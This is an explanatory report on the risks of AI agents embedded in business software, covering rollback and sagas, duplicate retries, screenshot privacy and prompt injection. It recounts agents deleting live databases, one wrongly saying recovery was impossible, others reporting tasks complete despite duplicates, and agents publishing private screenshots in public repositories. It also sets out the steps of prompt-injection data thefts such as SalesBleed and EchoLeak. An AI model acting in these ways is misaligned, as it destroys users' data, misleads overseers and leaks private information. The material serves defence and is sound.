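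In a database test, undoing the creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed. In a product with many customers, restoring Tuesday's database to fix one claim could erase every customer's work since then.

Snapshots also have to cover everything that changed together. Neon, which sells databases, notes that restoring an application's code without its data leaves broken queries and mismatched records. The agent's memory has to be restored too. If the product restores an empty amount field but the agent's history still shows it as filled, the agent may skip it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together while keeping a record of the failed attempt.

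*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes another design, in which the agent can call a rollback tool when its approach isn't working. The agent must give a reason, and it returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This relies on the agent recognising its own error. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair, so the user should have an undo button as well.

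### Transactions and sagas

A transaction groups several changes so that they all take effect or none do. Suppose create_claim has to save the amount, attach the receipt and notify the manager's queue. If the receipt fails to upload, the database discards the other changes too, and the manager never sees an incomplete claim. But a transaction doesn't check whether the amount is right, so it will commit a complete but wrong claim. It's also impractical to keep a transaction open for the two days a manager takes to approve a claim.

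For longer processes, database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga in 1987. A saga splits the process into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits separately and has its own compensating action Cᵢ. If step 4 fails after the first three have committed, the system runs

C₃, then C₂, then C₁.

A saga undoes its steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Unlike a transaction, a saga exposes its intermediate states, so a manager can approve a claim that the saga is about to withdraw.

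Work on applying these ideas to agents is recent. In the 2024 paper GoEX, Patil and colleagues argued that the software that runs a model should support undo and damage confinement, which means limiting in advance how much an action can affect (cited in Li, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, 2026). *POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems. SagaLLM (2025) generates compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026) keeps a stack of executed actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse, and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep each batch of changes.

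In SagaLLM, a model writes the recovery logic, so the compensating actions can be wrong too. The vendor of an embedded agent knows its own functions, so it can take the safer approach of writing and testing one compensating action for each function before release.

### Trial runs and TClone

In a trial run, the agent works in a copy of the live environment, and the result reaches the original only after a check. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) implements this for general computer-use agents. It runs the user's whole desktop in a container, an isolated group of programs with its own files and network. The copy includes open windows, browser sessions and the memory of running applications.

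TClone can fork the user's workspace into running copies, roll one copy back to an earlier version without touching the others, and commit a copy's results to the real workspace. The agent can therefore try several approaches side by side and keep the one that worked.

To make forks fast, TClone briefly pauses the desktop, records its running programs and lets the copy share their memory. Each side gets a private version of a memory page only when it changes that page. TClone writes the permanent backup to disk later, in the background.

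Huang and colleagues tested it on more than 600 tasks. Forking was up to 4.9 times faster than with KVM, which copies a whole virtual machine, and up to 3.4 times faster than with CRIU, which saves and restores running programs. Calls to the model also take time, so complete tasks finished at most 1.9 times faster than with KVM and 1.5 times faster than with CRIU. With 16 copies running at once, cloning took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 with CRIU. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle in general. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average rollback time of 1.86 milliseconds for agent sandboxes.

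TClone does not undo emails or payments. It closes connections to outside servers when it makes a copy. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the copy's network access or holding back external actions until someone approves them.

That limit applies to most of what an embedded agent does. The Lisbon claim is stored on the vendor's server, so claims filed from two copies of the user's desktop would still go into the same real account. The vendor would have to copy the server side instead, using a test account with the customer's settings but with payments and email disconnected. A trial there could reveal that create_claim turns €1.250,00 into €1.25, but not how the manager or the bank would respond. The live records might also change before the vendor applies the result.

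### When a retry files the claim twice

Sometimes an agent causes damage by trying to recover from an error. Suppose the agent calls create_claim and the server saves the claim, but the reply never arrives. The agent can't tell this apart from a request that never reached the server, so it tries again, and the user now has two claims.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a software layer that checks whether the first attempt worked before it allows a retry. The check can return true, false or unknown. It needs the third answer because a new record may take a while to appear in searches. It also has to inspect the record's contents, since an interrupted request may leave a claim without an amount. In the paper's simulation, the layer reduced duplicate actions without much effect on task success.

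Li's larger study shows that checking often fails when a request takes effect late. Nine models carried out tasks on six simulated services, with explicit instructions to perform each action exactly once. When the first request had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the first request took effect 90 seconds later, they did so in 56%. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate at 25%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 68%. Across the study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

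Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose an agent always completes the task within T seconds when the first request never reached the server. It must then resend the request by time T. Now suppose the first request is only slow, and takes effect later than T + λ, where λ is the time a new record takes to become visible. Until the agent resends, it sees the same thing in both cases, so it resends in both. In the second case, the service ends up with two claims.

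Waiting helps if the vendor can guarantee a maximum delay. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

A request key, also known as an idempotency key, lets the sender retry a request without guessing whether an earlier attempt succeeded. The sender attaches a unique identifier to the request and reuses it for every retry. The server stores the identifier with the result of whichever request arrives first. If it receives the same identifier again, it returns the existing claim instead of creating another.

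When Li made every relevant function accept such keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Agents retried slow requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries produced a duplicate.

The vendor's software should therefore create the key, without leaving it to the model. Mansoor and colleagues build theirs as

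k = hash(agent, action type, contents, time period).

The hash turns these inputs into a short key, and the same inputs always give the same key. Two genuine taxi fares of €12.50 in the same time period would therefore get the same key, and the server would drop the second. The software can avoid this by generating a new random key for each claim the user asks for, but it must save that key and reuse it for retries.

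The vendor of an embedded agent controls both the function the agent calls and the server, so it can require every call to carry an idempotency key, which lets the server recognize repeats. It can also protect clicks by generating a key when the form opens. The outside payment service needs its own key. AI Engineer notes that if a payment succeeds but the workflow loses the record, restarting the workflow may charge the customer again.

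### Two databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a product in which users build software by talking to an embedded agent. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Fortune, 2025).

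In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

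Replit's current documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, describes snapshots of a project's files, settings, conversation and database. By default, a rollback leaves the database unchanged. Users can choose to include the development database, but restoring the live one is a separate procedure. The default protects newer data from an accidental rollback, but a user who rolls back after a deletion might think the data is gone for good.

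The second case happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms and kept its data on Railway. It involved Cursor, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. When asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

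Crane could no longer reach the backups stored with the volume, so he restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane helped the firms rebuild the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe continued to bill them.

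Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* that Railway later recovered the data, and that Crane confirmed this on 27 April. Abdelwahab says Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's own embedded agent already held destructive changes for the user to review.

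In both cases a good copy existed, but the customer didn't know about it or couldn't access it. Other losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that cannot air.

### What an action log must record

Lemkin's agent misinformed him about what he could recover, so an agent's explanation is a poor basis for repair. The vendor's software should instead log the agent's actions as they happen. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, stresses that a system must record the information needed to undo an action when the action occurs, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. The survey found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

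For someone to reconstruct and reverse a run, the log should contain:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Run number, user, and the identity the agent acted under | Separates the agent's actions from the user's own |
| The user's request, and the versions of the model, instructions and functions | Finds other runs with the same fault |
| What the agent read, with each record's version number | Shows whether it misread the page or used old data |
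| Each action, with exact inputs and request key | Links retries to one intended action |
| The reply, including "unknown" after a timeout | Marks actions that someone must check |
| Old and new values, and the numbers of any new records | Supplies the state to restore |
| The undo function, its deadline and who may use it | Shows what is still possible |
| Exports, messages and payments that followed | Shows where the error went |

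A log like this meets only the first of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions. The person making the repair still needs permission to write the old values back, and should work from the last action to the first. Each reversal should also check for later changes, for example by resetting an amount to €1,250 only if the field still contains the agent's figure. In Waghmare and Sufi's database test, these conditional updates restored the old value when other rows had changed, but did not overwrite a row that someone had since edited.

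### Repairing a wrong claim at each stage

Suppose the agent swaps two digits and files the Lisbon claim for €1,520.00. The manager approves it, the product exports it to the accounting system, and the company pays the employee €270 too much. The options shrink at each stage:

| Mechanism | Draft | Filed | Approved and exported | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Restores the amount | Restores it if the user can reopen the claim | Corrects the claim, but not the accounting copy | Corrects the record, but moves no money |
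| Database snapshot | Restores the amount, but loses later work | Same | Same, and the accounting copy stays wrong | Can erase the record of a real payment |
| Transaction | Cancels the changes before they commit | No help | No help | No help |
| Saga | Rarely needed | Withdraws the claim and files a new one | Reverses the accounting entry and requests new approval | Also recovers the €270 |
| Trial copy | Lets the user discard the result | No help | No help | No help |
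| Request key | Prevents a second draft | Prevents a second claim | Prevents a second export | Prevents a second payment |

The request key detects repeated requests, so it can't correct a wrong amount that is sent only once. Restoring the snapshot after payment is dangerous because it returns the product to an earlier state without changing the payment company's records. PocketOS's old backup caused billing problems for the same reason.

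By the last stage, only the saga can recover the money. It could deduct €270 from the employee's next reimbursement, then correct the accounts and the claim. That works less well if the employee has left the company.

Besides asking for approval before irreversible actions, the vendor could hold approved claims for a day before paying them. The employee would be paid a little later, but anyone who spotted the €1,520 that day could correct it before any money moved. A wrong cost centre would probably still get through, since nobody has much reason to look for one within a day.

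## What data does an agent that watches the screen expose?

A log detailed enough to reverse a wrong claim also contains a copy of whatever the agent read, which is often more than the task needed. Suppose the Lisbon user manages a small team and asks the agent to file a train fare. The agent takes a screenshot to find the "New claim" button. The screenshot also shows three claims waiting for the user's approval, including one from a colleague, Marta, for taxis to a hospital. Also visible are the last digits of a bank account and a comment about somebody's late repayment.

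An agent that watches the screen can expose data incidentally, without any attacker. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate phones, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob a beach photo. While the agent looks for Bob and the photo, its screenshots also capture recent contacts, message previews, files and photos that the user did not ask for.

An agent may need to see an item for one task but not for another, so a fixed list of sensitive fields can't determine what to hide. Marta's claim is irrelevant to the train fare, but the agent has to read it if the manager asks for help approving it. Exposure also builds up during a run. If one screenshot shows a face beside a claim number and another shows a name beside the same number, anyone who has both screenshots can link the face to the name.

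### Where the image goes

The vendor sends the screenshot to the model provider, and either company may keep a copy. If the vendor's action log includes screenshots, a support engineer who opens it to find out why a claim went wrong will see Marta's taxis too.

ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's general computer-use agent, takes screenshots as it works. OpenAI keeps them until the user deletes the chat, then removes them from its systems within 90 days. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* gives a shorter limit of 30 days for ordinary chats, including any screenshots the user attaches, with exceptions for security, legal reasons and chats already separated from the account.

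Data retention terms also differ when an agent runs inside another company's product. According to OpenAI's listing for its agents in Slack, the customer's administrators can set the retention period, with a minimum of 90 days, and OpenAI promises to remove deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. Salesforce has stricter agreements, under which outside model providers agree to retain no data. But such an agreement binds only the model provider, so the software vendor's own logs can still hold the data.

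By default, OpenAI does not train models on business customers' data, including what the agent sees. It may train on Plus and Pro users' data, including screenshots, if they have opted in.

Only the account holder or an administrator can use these controls. Marta can't delete the manager's chat or opt out of training on it, and she probably doesn't know the screenshot exists.

### PixelLeak

On 29 September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had published internal screenshots where anyone could download them. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations, in more than 900 repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gives the exact number as 343 and calls them all tech firms, although Glow's list also includes healthcare and government organisations.

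Some agents leaked images after developers made an ordinary request: to change part of an interface and show reviewers the result. GitHub lets people attach images to a proposed change through the browser, but the agents worked from a command line, where that feature was missing. These agents instead put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checked a fix to an internal billing screen and then created a public repository in the developer's personal account for the screenshots, which showed a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images showed an internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two recordings showed the process of moving money. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots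 for code review, and in some large organisations the agent had found the tool on its own.

The workaround also spread among agents. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software vendor had saved it as a reusable skill. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product, some showing features that were weeks or months from release.

Glow gives few details of how it searched, and it sells security software, so the totals deserve some caution. But its laboratory test makes the mechanism quite convincing. The researchers asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. The agent worked out that GitHub would not show reviewers images from a private repository, and wrote, "so I created a new public repo".

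Security teams missed the leaks partly because they weren't looking in employees' personal GitHub repositories, which held the images in 93% of cases. These repositories are outside the company's GitHub organisation. Glow adds that scanners for leaked secrets read text, not images.

These agents could create public repositories, which an expenses product's agent presumably can't do, but many products have other ways to publish things, such as links that anyone can open, guest access and email exports. If an accountant outside the company can't open a receipt, an agent told to "make sure the accountant can see it" might switch the receipt to a public link. The vendor can prevent that by leaving public sharing out of the agent's functions, or by making every link the agent creates private.

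### Faults in Copilot and Asana

The best-documented exposures in office products did not involve screenshots. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that customers had marked confidential, despite data loss prevention policies meant to keep labelled content away from Copilot. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent and Drafts folders.

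Customers reported the fault on 21 January, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Microsoft started to roll out a fix in early February, but by the middle of the month it had not finished or said how many organisations the fault affected. CPO Magazine reports that confidential emails from before 20 February may have been affected. The fault therefore lasted around a month after the first reports, and nobody outside Microsoft knows when it began.

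Microsoft said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide, according to a statement printed in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. It also said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot returned only emails the user had written. England's National Health Service, whose support site carried a notice about the fault, told BBC News that the emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information was exposed, according to Ada Derana, which carried the BBC's report.

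That defence covers only one purpose of the label. A customer may also use the label to keep a document out of AI processing altogether, even when the person using the AI wrote it. Microsoft acknowledged this when it said the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience".

Microsoft has since announced a message that tells users when a policy has stopped Copilot from using content. This helps when the filter works, but if the filter fails, the user gets an answer without the message. A customer could check for such failures by planting a labelled email that contains an invented phrase and regularly asking Copilot about that phrase.

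On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a server that lets outside AI assistants read and change a user's Asana data through the Model Context Protocol. Asana requires users to log in and authorise each connection, but a bug in the server could still have shown one company's data to users at another. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the data included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected.

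Asana found the bug on 4 June, so the exposure could have lasted nearly five weeks. UpGuard (2025) found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another company's data. Asana's status notices, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the shutdown as "maintenance" from 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. The server returned on 17 June. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana had fixed the code and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana also offered customers logs and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs.

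Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, which makes it hard for other vendors to learn from the case. They can still test for the same kind of leak by creating two fictional customers, giving one a record with a distinctive name, and having the other's agent search for that record after every release.

In both cases the failure was in the code that decides which records reach the model. A vendor that stopped using screenshots would still need that code to work correctly.

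### Masking fields and reading text instead of images

A vendor can replace sensitive values with placeholders before anything reaches the model, so that "Marta" becomes "PERSON_1". How well this works depends on whether the software masks text or pixels. *ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) tested both in May, along with whether models disclose personal data while working. Beaumont works for a company that makes screen-recording software.

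On 422 short pieces of screen text, such as window titles and accessibility labels, the best general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, caught all the personal data in 91% and 88% of cases. Google Cloud DLP and Microsoft Presidio, two established masking tools, did so in 38% and 35%. Beaumont says these tools did worse because they were built for documents, whereas screen text consists of fragments.

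On screenshots, the same general models covered everything they were meant to in fewer than 5% of cases. They could read the names but couldn't draw accurate boxes around them. A small detector that Beaumont trained reached 95%, but he tested it on artificial screens from the same generator that produced its training data, so he expects it to do worse on real ones. Newer general models may also draw better boxes, but using a provider's model to redact a screenshot would still give the provider the original, which defeats much of the purpose.

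Beaumont's third test shows why telling an agent to be discreet is weak protection. He planted four pieces of personal data in material that a computer-use agent reads during a task, then asked for a brief summary or next step. GPT-5.5 left out all four in 64% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 20%. Each model had only 25 runs, so the exact order could be due to chance. All three models almost always recognised personal data when asked to find it, but often repeated it when doing another task.

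These results favour page structure over images for an embedded agent. The vendor can mark the bank account field as private in the code, so no model has to recognise it. But page structure can also expose more than a screenshot. Sending the whole page tree might reveal 200 old claims when a screenshot would have shown ten.

Text can expose sensitive data too. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that read all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords after it couldn't find its configuration file. Even when sending text, the vendor has to choose which parts of the page to include, and the agent still needs an image to read the photographed receipt.

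### Processing the screen locally

Software on the user's device can remove data before it leaves. Beaumont's detector takes about 0.3 seconds per screenshot on an ordinary processor, which is probably fast enough for a product to run it at each step.

Local processing matters most for a computer-use agent, because its screenshots can include other applications that the agent's supplier would otherwise never see. It matters less for an agent that reads only its own product. The expenses vendor already stores Marta's claim, so there is no point in hiding it from the vendor. The new recipient is the model provider, and the vendor can filter the data on its own server before passing it on. That filter is easier to maintain than one on every user's laptop, but it doesn't protect the data from the vendor's own logs and staff.

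### CAPED and releasing only what the task needs

CAPED, which Shen and colleagues published in June 2026, tries to send a remote model only the parts of a phone screen that the current task requires. It works in five steps:

1. A small local model reads the request and lists what the agent may need, as an app, a subject and a type. For the train fare, that might be the expenses app, "train receipt" and "item". It also replaces names in the request with placeholders.
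2. CAPED classifies the screen, mainly by app. It shows everything on a settings screen, hides images in a photo gallery, and hides both text and images in a list of messages.
3. It divides the screenshot into pieces of text, icons and images.
4. It compares hidden pieces with the list. Text has to match the subject or be close in meaning, and a vision model checks whether an image shows the right thing.
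5. It covers whatever remains hidden and sends the edited screenshot.

Shen and colleagues summarise the decision as

exposure(e | s, τ) = resolve(C(s), T(τ), M(e), V(e, τ)).

Whether an element on the screen is hidden depends on the default for that kind of screen, what the task needs, whether the element is text or an image, and the evidence that it matches. Marta's claim can therefore be hidden during one task and visible during the next.

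To measure leakage, the researchers planted private facts in 28 tasks and gave each fact a weight w from 1 to 3. A name usually counted as 1, a private message as 2, and a medical or financial fact as 3. A second model, GPT-5.4, then looked through all the screenshots from a run and marked which facts it could find. Facts that the task required did not count. The leakage rate is

Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where λᵢ is 1 if fact i leaked and 0 if it did not. Suppose the expenses screens contain a colleague's name (1), a private message (2) and a hospital visit (3). If the name and the visit are visible, the rate is (1 + 3)/6, or 0.67. Covering the visit reduces it to 0.17.

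The table gives the average leakage over runs in which the agent fully completed the task.

| Apps | Tasks | Raw screenshots | Text masking only | CAPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock shopping, messaging and health apps | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| Local files, gallery and text messages | 10 | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.254 |
| Gmail, Drive and Photos | 9 | 0.433 | 0.402 | 0.347 |
| All | 28 | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.268 |

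Overall, CAPED cut leakage by about 65%, while masking text alone made almost no difference. The agent completed 25 of the 28 tasks with CAPED and 24 without it. On the real services in the third row, CAPED cut leakage by only about 20%. Their screens mix the item the agent needs closely with other messages and thumbnails, as a busy business product might.

Knowing the task was essential. When the researchers removed the first step, leakage fell to 0.028, but the agent completed only nine tasks because CAPED had hidden things the agent needed. They counted only completed runs because an agent that makes little progress also leaks very little.

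CAPED hurt performance more clearly on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks. The agent, a fairly small open model called GUI-Owl-7B, completed 77 tasks with raw screenshots and 64 with CAPED. It completed 19 tasks only without CAPED and six only with it. After inspecting the 19 failures, Shen and colleagues attributed seven mainly to CAPED and the others to problems with the test environment or to runs that could succeed under different conditions. CAPED also added about 2.3 seconds to each step and another 5.7 seconds at the start of each task. The prototype ran on a test computer, so the delays could differ on a phone.

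CAPED has two weaknesses that matter for business software. It treats unfamiliar screens as public, which keeps the agent working but exposes everything on them. It also leaks more when the request is open-ended, such as "find my latest receipt", which is how expense claims often start, because the agent has to browse before it is clear which item it needs.

The vendor of an embedded agent could avoid some of these problems. It knows every screen in its own product, so the agent doesn't have to encounter unfamiliar ones. For a request like "find my latest receipt", the vendor could provide a function that finds the newest receipt on the server and returns only that one, so the model never sees the others. Nobody has yet published a test of this approach comparable to CAPED's.

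### Can the user consent for Marta?

CAPED hides data the task doesn't need, but a task can need another person's data. Vendors usually ask the user or the customer to agree to the processing, but not the person whose data it is, such as Marta.

One way to judge such cases is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of data is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. A flow has five elements: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of data, and the conditions under which it moves. Changing only the recipient can make a flow improper. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

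Marta sent her manager a claim that disclosed a hospital visit so that the company would pay her back. When the manager files an unrelated train fare and the agent's screenshot includes her claim, the information reaches a new recipient for a new purpose. The manager can consent to the use of their own bank details, but on this theory that consent doesn't cover Marta, because it doesn't change the conditions under which she shared the hospital visit.

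One could reasonably reply that Marta already expects the expenses product to store her claim, probably on servers the vendor rents from another company, and that she doesn't approve each of those firms separately. If the model provider processes the image only to operate the product and then deletes it, the provider may be little different from the hosting company. This argument is fairly persuasive when the agent is helping to approve her claim, since that is why she submitted it. It is weaker for the train fare, where sending her data helps neither her nor the approval process.

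The manager's consent is an even weaker justification for retaining Marta's data or training a model on it. A host that keeps her claim so she can be paid is serving her purpose, but a provider that trains a model on it isn't, even if the manager opted in. The manager can decide what happens to their own data, but the screenshot doesn't separate it from Marta's.

Norms can also change. If Marta's company tells employees that an AI agent will read their claims during approval, later claimants will share their data under different expectations. Under contextual integrity, Nissenbaum allows a new data flow that serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. An agent's access to claims might qualify if it speeds up reimbursement. But notice alone isn't enough to justify that access, because an employee who needs the money back has little choice about filing the claim.

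The theory also explains why Microsoft's answer about confidential emails was incomplete. Microsoft found that the summaries went only to people who could already read the emails. But the label also required that Copilot not process those emails, and the fault broke that requirement even if no one new saw their contents.

The vendor can avoid the problem fairly easily for the train fare. The agent doesn't need the approval queue to file the manager's own claim, so the vendor can give it a blank claim form so that it doesn't see Marta's taxi expenses.

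## How can outsiders' text redirect the agent?

Some of the text an agent reads comes from people outside the company. Suppose an expenses product lets hotels email receipts into a user's account, and a stranger sends one containing instructions for the agent to look up the user's bank details and put them in a link. When the user asks the agent to file the receipt, the agent has to read it and may follow those instructions too. This attack is called prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't need to log in or message the agent directly.

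### Why the model can't reliably tell instructions from data

The vendor's instructions, the user's request and any outside document, such as a hotel receipt, all reach the model as one sequence of text. The vendor's software inserts markers showing where each part came from, and model providers train their models to give less authority to text from outsiders. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will always do this, and an attacker can look for wording that makes it follow instructions in the outside text.

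Early web applications had a similar problem. They pasted a visitor's input into a database command, so a visitor could type something that changed the command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, because a model interprets outside text and decides what to do about it in the same computation.

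Hines and colleagues (2024) tried stronger markers in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They altered all outside text in a recognisable way, for example by putting a special character between words, and told the model never to obey text that looked like that. This cut the attacks' success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%, but those attacks weren't designed to beat the markers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, including this one, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

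Embedded agents are especially exposed because many products are built to collect text from strangers. A help desk stores tickets, a sales system stores enquiries, and a mailbox accepts almost anything. A general computer-use agent also reads strangers' text when it browses the web, but an embedded agent finds it among the company's own records, where the user has less reason to be suspicious.

### Three conditions for theft

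An injected instruction can steal data only if three conditions hold together. Willison (2025) calls them the "lethal trifecta":

- The agent reads untrusted text.
- Private data is within its reach.
- Some route can carry data out to the attacker.

The hotel receipt meets the first condition, the bank details meet the second, and a link or image that contacts an outside server meets the third.

Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft. If the agent never reads the receipt, the attacker can't instruct it. If the model that reads the receipt has access to nothing else, the attacker can only get back the text they wrote. If nothing can leave the product, an agent following the attacker's instructions might show the bank details to the user, who already knows them.

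That only addresses data theft, though. An agent that can't send data out could still follow an outsider's instruction to delete old claims or change the account that receives reimbursements.

### SalesBleed

In September 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that met all three conditions. Unlike most of the benchmark evidence on agent failures, this finding comes from an embedded agent. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes an attack that started with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns a form on a company's public website into sales records. It worked as follows:

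1. The attacker submitted the form with instructions hidden in it. Salesforce stored the text as a new lead, meaning a possible customer.
2. Later, an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent read the text and followed the instructions.
3. The agent looked up other customer records, including company names and deal sizes.
4. It put that data in the address of an image. Loading the image sent the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

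The employee did not click anything. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, Agentforce could tell the employee that it had blocked the content when the data had already left. The lead stayed in the database, so each new request about it gave the attacker another chance.

Zenity found a second route through Slack, which automatically contacts a linked site to build a preview. Separately, the agent could post in Slack threads without asking the user or clearly showing who had started the action. An outsider could therefore use a company's agent to send phishing messages to its staff, and most people would trust these more than an email from a stranger.

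Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. According to Poireault, Salesforce fixed the bypass of its link filter on 18 August, which closed the route for customer records. The Slack repairs took longer. 三村 (2026) writes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages now showed who was behind them, and confirmed the last fix on 21 September. Risky Slack actions now need the user's approval by default. Public sources show no real attacks.

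In Zenity's test, the agent could read customer accounts as well as leads. An agent that only had to summarise new leads wouldn't need that access, and tighter permissions would have left the attacker much less to steal.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot series

Researchers have repeatedly shown similar thefts from Microsoft's Copilot products. The table includes one consumer product, Copilot Personal, because the technique used against it was close to the one used against the business version.

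| Attack | Product | Data within reach | What the victim did | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Internal memos, strategy documents, personal identifiers | Used Copilot as normal | By 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Emails, calendar entries, indexed files | Clicked one link | Early June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts | Clicked one link | 18 August 2026 |
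| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Work emails, chats and files | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and the repair took about five months. The attack began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

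In SearchLeak and CoSnitch, both found by the security company Varonis, a link to a genuine Microsoft address carried the attacker's instructions to Copilot, which treated them as the user's own request. Even perfect marking of outside text would not have stopped this, because the instructions arrived as user input.

SearchLeak could reach whatever the signed-in user could. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that this included one-time login codes and password-reset links, which often stay valid for several minutes. A thief could use those to get into other accounts. Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use.

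CoSnitch could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page. Changing the password didn't remove the instructions. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft took until August to fix them, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Varonis found no evidence of abuse, and Breached.company says business versions of Copilot were not affected.

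On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that all start with an unread email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that one attack got data out through an image, another through a document that Copilot had created, and the third through code that Copilot ran. Cato reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft closed the code route first. Cato knows of no real attacks. Some of its researchers had earlier found EchoLeak while at Aim Security, which Cato bought in 2025.

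The lack of known EchoLeak attacks is reassuring, but it isn't strong evidence that none happened, because neither victims nor their administrators would have seen anything unusual. Microsoft can search its own records once it knows what an attack looks like, but customers have little evidence to examine.

### Why closing single routes has not ended the series

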